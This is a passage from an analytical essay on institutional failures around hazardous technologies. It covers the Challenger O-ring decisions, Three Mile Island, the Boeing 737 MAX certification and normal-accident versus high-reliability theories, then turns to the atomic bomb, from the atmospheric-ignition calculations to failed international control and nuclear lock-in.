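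Voters probably reward governments even less for preparing for a new technology's first disaster than for preparing for floods. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of flood defences because storms test them repeatedly. A government that prevents a technology's first disaster has no such record to show voters, and may seem to have spent money on a false alarm. Voters also have more reason to doubt the benefit, since they cannot be sure that the danger exists or that officials know how to reduce it.

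The county data concern public spending and are much weaker evidence about regulation, whose costs fall first on companies. Voters might welcome a restriction that seems to cost them nothing, even if the technology it restricts is safe.

The pandemic index's designers could draw on long experience of epidemics when they chose what to measure, and their top-ranked country still did poorly. Anyone designing a similar index for a new technology would have to guess which preparations matter. Effective government would probably help against an unfamiliar danger too, but building it takes far longer than writing an emergency plan.

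## Accident investigations inside organisations

Accident investigators can read internal memos and question the people who wrote them, so they can often find out what officials told each other before a government acted, which votes and budgets don't record. Most theories of how organisations fail are based on a small number of accidents investigated in this way.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

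Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to a test in 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in the test it opened slightly. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol thought the problem was minor, and the design was kept. In 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA then waived its own rule requiring a backup, but many of the people involved continued to assume that the joint had one.

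Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. When two more rings burned in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the damage could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. That ring had never sealed. Only the backup ring had held, and it was burned too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six launches.

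A safety check caused part of the damage. Technicians tested the rings by blowing air into each joint, which left holes in the putty that hot gas later shot through. At the original low pressures, one of the first nine flights had a damaged joint between segments. After technicians raised the pressure, more than half of flights did. Thiokol and Marshall knew about this effect but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring.

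Cold weather was the other danger. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and more soot leaked past them than ever before. Thiokol then squeezed rings in a laboratory and released them. At 75°F a ring took 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal, and at 50°F it still had not after ten minutes. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing on the cold launch, but NASA's most senior officials saw a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill a crew.

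Managers took each safe return as evidence that the margin was wide enough. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. If the risk was 1 in 100 per launch, as NASA's engineers thought, the shuttle still had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so those flights gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. (NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two.)

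### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the space shuttle Challenger's launch the next morning. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference that evening with Marshall's managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F because nobody knew how they would behave.

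Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. The engineers' evidence also had a weakness, since soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F too. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

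Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. the company rejoined the call and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

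Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night Thiokol's engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. There was almost no evidence about launches below 53°F, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Reversing the burden of proof therefore decided the matter. Thiokol had first suggested waiting until the afternoon, a minor delay compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. Mulloy seems to have been weighing a much longer disruption, a permanent rule that could ground the shuttle for months.

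Better evidence was available. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at anywhere from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Without one of the 20 warm flights, whose boosters were lost at sea and couldn't be inspected, the chance is about 1 in 250. The count is also flawed because the commission drew the line between cold and warm flights after the disaster and included only joints between segments, the kind that failed. Rings in the nozzle joints had burned on warm days too. But anyone at Thiokol or Marshall could have made the same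 comparison before the launch, so this was an institutional failure.

The officials with the final say on the launch heard nothing about the argument over the rings. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the rings. He later explained that managers at his level had already settled that question. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known, though he was speaking with hindsight.

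### Drift or gamble

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger disaster to the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept a breach of a safety standard because no disaster has followed. She had spent years studying NASA's records, and she rejected what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers understood the danger and risked seven lives to keep to the schedule.

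NASA engineers found damage that the design did not allow, analysed it and judged it tolerable. The next flight returned safely, so they came to expect that much damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage from recent flights rather than with the original design, which allowed none. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a booster manager who said after the disaster that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly".

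Someone who knowingly gambles has a reason to hide the evidence, but Thiokol and Marshall documented the damage and discussed it in formal reviews. Mulloy testified that he rejected Thiokol's December 1985 proposal to stop tracking the problem, although staff mistakenly recorded it as closed. Boisjoly himself had thought it reasonable to keep flying in normal temperatures. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) stress that the people who authorised the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe.

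Vaughan's theory explains the final evening less well. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers had overruled the engineers. Normalisation probably explains why NASA kept flying for four years with damaged seals, while commercial pressure probably explains why Thiokol reversed its position in half an hour. The difference matters for prevention, because the threat of punishment can deter only people who know they are taking a risk.

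NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punctured a wing. Sedlar and colleagues note that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions and that NASA had downgraded the problem only months before. They also cite research showing that reports of anomalies declined over the missions before each disaster. The researchers attribute this to normalisation, though reports would also decline if engineers were fixing faults. *Columbia* is still strong evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she had published it seven years earlier and NASA's managers knew the history of *Challenger* well.

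### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

NASA's engineers had years to study a fault they could see and measure. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee, however well people run them. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it.

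More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, but the building contained nearly all the radioactive material.

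Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. At Three Mile Island, the operators saw a rising water level while the reactor was losing water. He called a system tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can work out the cause. The first failures at the plant followed one another within seconds. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can wait a week if the lecturer is ill. A dam is tightly coupled, but it fails in fairly simple ways.

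Engineers can't test every combination of failures in a complex system. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Extra safety devices add parts and therefore combinations, and a precaution can itself do damage, as the leak check on the shuttle's seals did. Perrow called accidents caused by such combinations "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they happen rarely. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons but could keep chemical plants and air travel and make them safer.

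Charles Perrow's main example of an accident caused by complexity, Three Mile Island, is weaker than it looks. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so no serious damage followed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued from such facts that the accident was an ordinary failure of management. Complexity explains why the operators were confused, but the engineer's warning might have told them what to do if the company had passed it on.

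Barkett and colleagues interpret the accident as a case of normalisation, describing years of minor anomalies and improvised workarounds at the reactor. This account is doubtful because the reactor had entered commercial service only three months before the accident. The missed warning from Ohio fits better with structural secrecy, another mechanism they discuss, in which divisions of labour and chains of command keep safety information from the people who need it.

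### The 737 MAX and delegated oversight

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had been under pressure from Airbus, which was selling a new fuel-efficient version of its A320. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the old 737 design because this was quicker and cheaper than developing a new aircraft. If regulators accepted the result as a variant of the 737, airlines would also avoid costly simulator training for pilots.

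The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pitched steeply upward, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down. The first version acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle and strong acceleration, and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Acceleration is weak at low speeds, so engineers removed that condition, and they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect in slower air. A single sensor on the side of the nose could now trigger this larger movement, and MCAS could repeat it each time the pilots corrected it.

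Boeing assessed each change as acceptable, partly by assuming that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, yet it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing told regulators the system had already worked well in a military tanker. The tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, so its record was poor evidence about a version that used only one.

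Kroll and colleagues draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as a product of how parts interact, so that one can happen even when every part works as specified. The two 737 MAX crashes nearly fit this description. A sensor gave false readings on both flights, but the software responded to them exactly as Boeing had designed it to. Like Perrow's normal accidents, the crashes arose from how parts interacted, but reviewers could have found this flaw in an ordinary review by asking what would happen if the sensor failed.

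The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for such reviews, but it had long delegated much of the work to manufacturers, who have more engineers and know their aircraft better. The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf, and they reported to FAA staff. In 2009, Boeing began selecting these engineers itself, and they reported to its own managers. An engineer who raised a serious objection could now delay the employer's most important product. The FAA left most of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Barkett and colleagues report that congressional investigators later found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own engineers on some certification questions.

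After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its roughly 45-year lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and reminded pilots how to switch off the system that moves the tail. The second crash came less than five months later. The FAA's decision looks more like a deliberate calculation than anything in the *Challenger* records, although it relied on an assumption about pilots that the first crash had already cast doubt on.

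Delegation cannot be the whole explanation. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, accidents on scheduled US passenger airlines killed only one passenger, and these airlines flew aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify under earlier versions of delegation. Delegation may be especially dangerous when a company is under pressure to describe a major change as a minor one, because the regulator then has none of its own staff looking closely enough to notice.

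### Hazardous organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began studying organisations that ought to have had many accidents but had few, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their examples were air traffic control, a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within a minute or so of each other on a crowded deck.

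The group found that these organisations shared several habits. Leaders put safety ahead of output. Important tasks had backups, and people trained constantly. In urgent situations, whoever knew most made the decisions, so even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also tried to learn from small mistakes. In one often-retold case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and formally praised the sailor the next day.

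Perrow's supporters reply that these organisations are easier to run safely than they look, because air traffic controllers can keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling, and aircraft carriers have large budgets and practise the same operation thousands of times. The research also has the opposite selection problem to accident investigations, because the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records and so could not tell whether less reliable ones had the same habits. Normal accident theory is hard to test, because its supporters can always respond to a long safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet, and because Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling in advance.

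The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of the US nuclear arsenal. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group. American leaders desperately wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear explosion or war, the military was disciplined and had many backups, and neither accident had happened. Sagan searched the records for near misses, which should have been rare if the Berkeley group's optimistic theory was right.

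He found many, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At a base in Minnesota, a guard shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon.

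Sagan also found a case in which a backup created a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but caused no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which was the signal they expected from a Soviet attack.

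Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the military often learned little from these events, because commanders had reasons to protect their reputations and secrecy kept reports from circulating. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations did far better than expected, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. He regarded the two approaches as complementary. A reader inclined towards the Berkeley view can count the Wisconsin incident as the system working, because someone did stop the fighters.

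The record cannot settle this, because it depends on how close each near miss came to disaster. Suppose there were 20 serious ones. If each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, all 20 would still have ended safely 36% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, the figure would be 82%. Both are compatible with what happened. Sagan did show that an absence of disasters can conceal a great deal of danger, which weakens any claim of reliability based on the outcome alone. (Experiments on near misses suggest that managers often draw the reassuring conclusion anyway.)

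### How general the pattern is

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened independent oversight. They argue that all four are now at work in companies developing AI. To show that the pattern is general, they cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies of high-risk industries. They say the review found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail.

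The review was not designed to support so strong a conclusion. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for terms such as "normalization of deviance" and excluded studies that did not refer to the idea. Researchers mostly use that phrase when they think they have found an example, so the search would probably have missed a study of a refinery where standards held. Sedlar and colleagues also did not rate the quality of the studies, because most of the literature is conceptual. They wanted to find out how researchers use the concept, and they call the framework they built from the review preliminary. The review does show that specialists in many industries recognise the pattern, which would be surprising if it were limited to NASA.

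Barkett and colleagues are more careful about their own three accidents, which they chose because the records are so detailed. They say such cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also concede that the full evidence for normalisation exists only after a disaster. Before the disaster, the same documents may show an organisation learning which rules it can safely relax. For example, an engineer may sign the same form to accept a small crack whether they have tested it carefully or merely got used to it.

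They suggest a way to tell learning from drift while an organisation is still intact. It is probably learning if it changes its standards when new safety evidence arrives, and probably drifting if it loosens them when a competitor moves ahead. NASA's limits for O-ring damage would have been hard to classify, because new tests accompanied some of the changes. This method would be more informative if researchers applied it to many organisations at once, including those that never have an accident.

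## The decision to build and keep the atomic bomb

The decisions to build and keep the atomic bomb span from 1939 to the present, much longer than the few years that accident investigators usually study before a single disaster. The people who made these decisions often recorded their reasons. Many of them saw early on that the bomb would change world politics, so ignorance of its importance cannot explain what they did.

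### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how quickly physicists in several countries realised that this might make a bomb possible. The Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the idea secret. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but gave way to the majority. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April, and by the end of April Germany had begun a secret military project. One team had ended the secrecy for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, but the secret would probably not have lasted anyway, because several physicists had thought of the chain reaction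 independently.

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, wrote the memorandum that started the British atomic bomb programme. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb and that the best defence was to threaten Germany with the same weapon. Frisch later explained that he had kept pursuing the idea because some German scientists had probably had it too.

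Ord thinks this fear was reasonable, and the evidence supports him. Germany committed to nuclear research before the United States did, and in April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could multiply neutrons, three months before the Americans did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the atomic bomb. But about half of Germany's leading nuclear physicists had emigrated after Hitler came to power, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942.

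The Americans did not know this. They spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, so they spent more than 99% of the money after Germany had almost dropped out of the race. Starting the project was still not an institutional failure, because nobody in Washington could have ruled out a German bomb in 1942. It is harder to excuse how little the Americans did to check, since they did not send a dedicated intelligence mission to Europe until the end of 1943.

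### Whether a test could set fire to the air

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, in Michigan.

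Bethe did the first check. In 1991 he told the journalist John Horgan that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, as Horgan records in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller later asked Konopinski to do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe and Konopinski both had to rely on theory.

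The fullest account of the calculation is a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first test. A fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons radiating X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The report defined a "safety factor", the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). If the factor is above 1, the fire dies out.

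Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they touched. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, just above 100 billion degrees. Atomic bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. By the report's figures, heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have taken more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

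The report ended less confidently, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. In the early 1950s, according to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed. Soon after the war, Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and by 1976 he was calling it "simply impossible".

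The most famous number in this story is much less reliable. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. In her account, which Inside Science quotes, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's article gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip. Bethe said that no such probability ever existed and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no threshold, but says the bomb must not be built without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

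In 1942, Oppenheimer and Compton certainly discussed the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they wanted more work on it. The claim that they set a threshold of three in a million for abandoning the bomb rests on one magazine article published 17 years later. It would also have been a strange standard, because about 2.3 billion people were alive, and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

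No calculation could have supported so small a probability anyway, because the calculation itself might have been wrong. Suppose one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, and disaster follows in one in a hundred of those cases. The risk from error alone is then ten in a million, however small the calculated figure. Ord's example of such an error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos physicists predicted an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT, but it was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

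A threefold error would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at 100 billion degrees, but the bombs came nowhere near that temperature, so Bethe had good reason for his confidence. Ord's criticism of the procedure is still valid. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, the physicists wanted the bomb to work, and Konopinski, who did the main check, had been at the Berkeley meeting. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately while another group argued against going ahead. That would have occupied a few physicists for a few weeks, which is very little effort compared with the possible loss.

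### Why the work continued without a German rival

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found papers belonging to the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of the year because the original reason for the project no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

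One reason is that the project's leaders had never intended the bomb for Germany alone. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project was already discussing the Japanese fleet as the best first target. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Nobody in authority had promised to stop if Germany failed to build a bomb, so nobody had to reconsider when the news came.

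Many of the scientists, however, had joined because of Germany. Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, and they most often said they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others, he wrote in 1985, hoped to shorten the war with Japan or feared that leaving would harm their careers, and most were content to let someone else decide. His account relies on his own memory of events forty years earlier. Scientists also had little opportunity to question the policy. Ord recounts that in 1941 Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Roosevelt's adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists had thought about the consequences more carefully than the politicians.

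The project had also become enormous. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts its wartime cost at about $2 billion and shows that staff and spending peaked around 1944. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what the money had bought. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to use the bomb. But the work's continuation can be explained without it. By late 1944 most of the money had been spent, and finishing a weapon that might end the war would have looked worthwhile even to someone who ignored past spending.

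Officials considered alternatives to bombing cities late and briefly. In June 1945 a panel of four physicists reluctantly concluded that no harmless demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman to tell Japan the terms and give it a chance to surrender before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and like the warning about *Challenger*'s seals, it never reached the person who could act on it. The Allies' public warning to Japan did not mention a new weapon.

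The Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many. The main argument for using the bombs was that an invasion of Japan would have killed more. Ord accepts that this made sense but adds that the Allies would have needed to invade only because they insisted on unconditional surrender.

### The failure of international control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began warning in 1944 that the bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it and invite them to help control it. According to Ord, Roosevelt liked the idea and sent Bohr to Churchill, who rejected it. The plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already supplying the bomb's secrets, but neither leader knew that.

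Truman's government tried again after the war. According to a report from GovAI, a research centre, the problem was to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led its expert advisers, who included Oppenheimer. Their March 1946 report rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors, because a country could openly prepare uranium for power stations and then use the same plants to make bombs.

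The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium mines and dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended, because opening its own mine would break the rules, and others would notice long before it had a bomb. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

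Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto them. The Soviet Union objected because it was usually outvoted at the United Nations and relied on its veto. It also objected to the order of the steps, because the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to foreigners near the beginning.

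Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Americans would not give up their bombs in return for a promise. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

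Acheson and Lilienthal thought that Baruch's changes had ruined the plan's chances. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. But Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out Soviet bomb programme in August 1945, months before the Americans proposed anything. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans had offered.

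The disagreement is ultimately about whether the Soviet Union would have stopped if it had been sure that the United States had stopped too. If so, better verification and a fairer order of steps might have produced an agreement. If Stalin wanted the bomb regardless, no redrafting could have helped. His actions fit the second view better, but he took them after Hiroshima, and after his allies had kept the project from him for years. Nobody can know how he would have answered Bohr's offer in 1944. Oppenheimer thought the opportunity had been real. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that when someone asked him in 1965 about talks to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after Trinity.

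### How governments came to depend on the bomb

After the first Soviet test, in August 1949, American officials debated in secret whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon up to a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb. A committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme. Two of its members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to pledge not to build the weapon either, since a test by any of them would probably be detectable. Truman approved the programme in January 1950, after a meeting of a few minutes in which he mainly wanted to know whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

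*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) tries to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. In international relations, "macrosecuritisation" means convincing people that something threatens the survival of all humanity and justifies extraordinary measures. The article argues that leaders never agreed that the bomb was such a threat. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, governments had built their defence around the bomb and it had become very hard to give up. The article treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma.

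Leaders had some knowledge of the danger in those early years. At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air worldwide. But the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, far too few to threaten humanity, and scientists did not describe nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, until the 1980s. Truman's doubts were therefore fairly reasonable for the weapons that existed, though he may have underestimated how many would follow.

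The article's second argument is about why countries keep nuclear weapons even after people have accepted the danger. The weapons appear to make major wars rarer, but a nuclear war would be far worse than any earlier one. People alive today enjoy most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. Keeping the weapons can therefore look attractive to every generation, even though a small yearly risk adds up. According to the article, governments would face a similar trap if they cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, because temperatures could soar if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying.

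Citizens do not seem to calculate in this selfish way. In surveys during and after the Cold War, many Americans and Russians said nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues identified two main reasons. People saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were already hurting them, and they believed they could do nothing about nuclear war.

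The second reason makes a low ranking more sensible than it looks, because a voter gains little by demanding action on a problem that seems to have no solution. It also gives politicians little reason to look for a solution. (The extinction surveys found a similar combination of considerable fear and low priority.)

In *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, Walker (2020) describes how a state becomes locked into keeping nuclear weapons. It builds factories, bases and command systems to support the weapons, and its armed forces rewrite their plans to use them. Rival states respond, which makes the original threat more real. The bomb becomes part of the nation's identity, and officials who question deterrence risk losing their influence over nuclear policy. Finally, other governments accept the situation and stop pressing for change.

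Several states have abandoned nuclear programmes before completing them, but Walker finds no "fully-fledged" nuclear state that has given up its weapons. He does not count South Africa, which built seven warheads and dismantled them, because it had never deployed them or become dependent on them in other ways. That may be right, but it makes his claim hard to disprove, since any state that disarmed might not have been fully fledged. The sample is also small, as only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Lock-in has been weaker for the size of arsenals than for possession, with the world's stockpile falling from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

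### Whether deterrence has succeeded

Many strategists would deny that keeping the bomb was a failure. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, which killed perhaps 80 million people, and they have not fought another since. A leader may start a conventional war because he wrongly expects to win, but he cannot expect to gain from a war that destroys his own cities. In 1962 both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made concessions to avoid a war over the missiles in Cuba. On this view, officials who refuse to disarm are protecting a valuable peace among the great powers.

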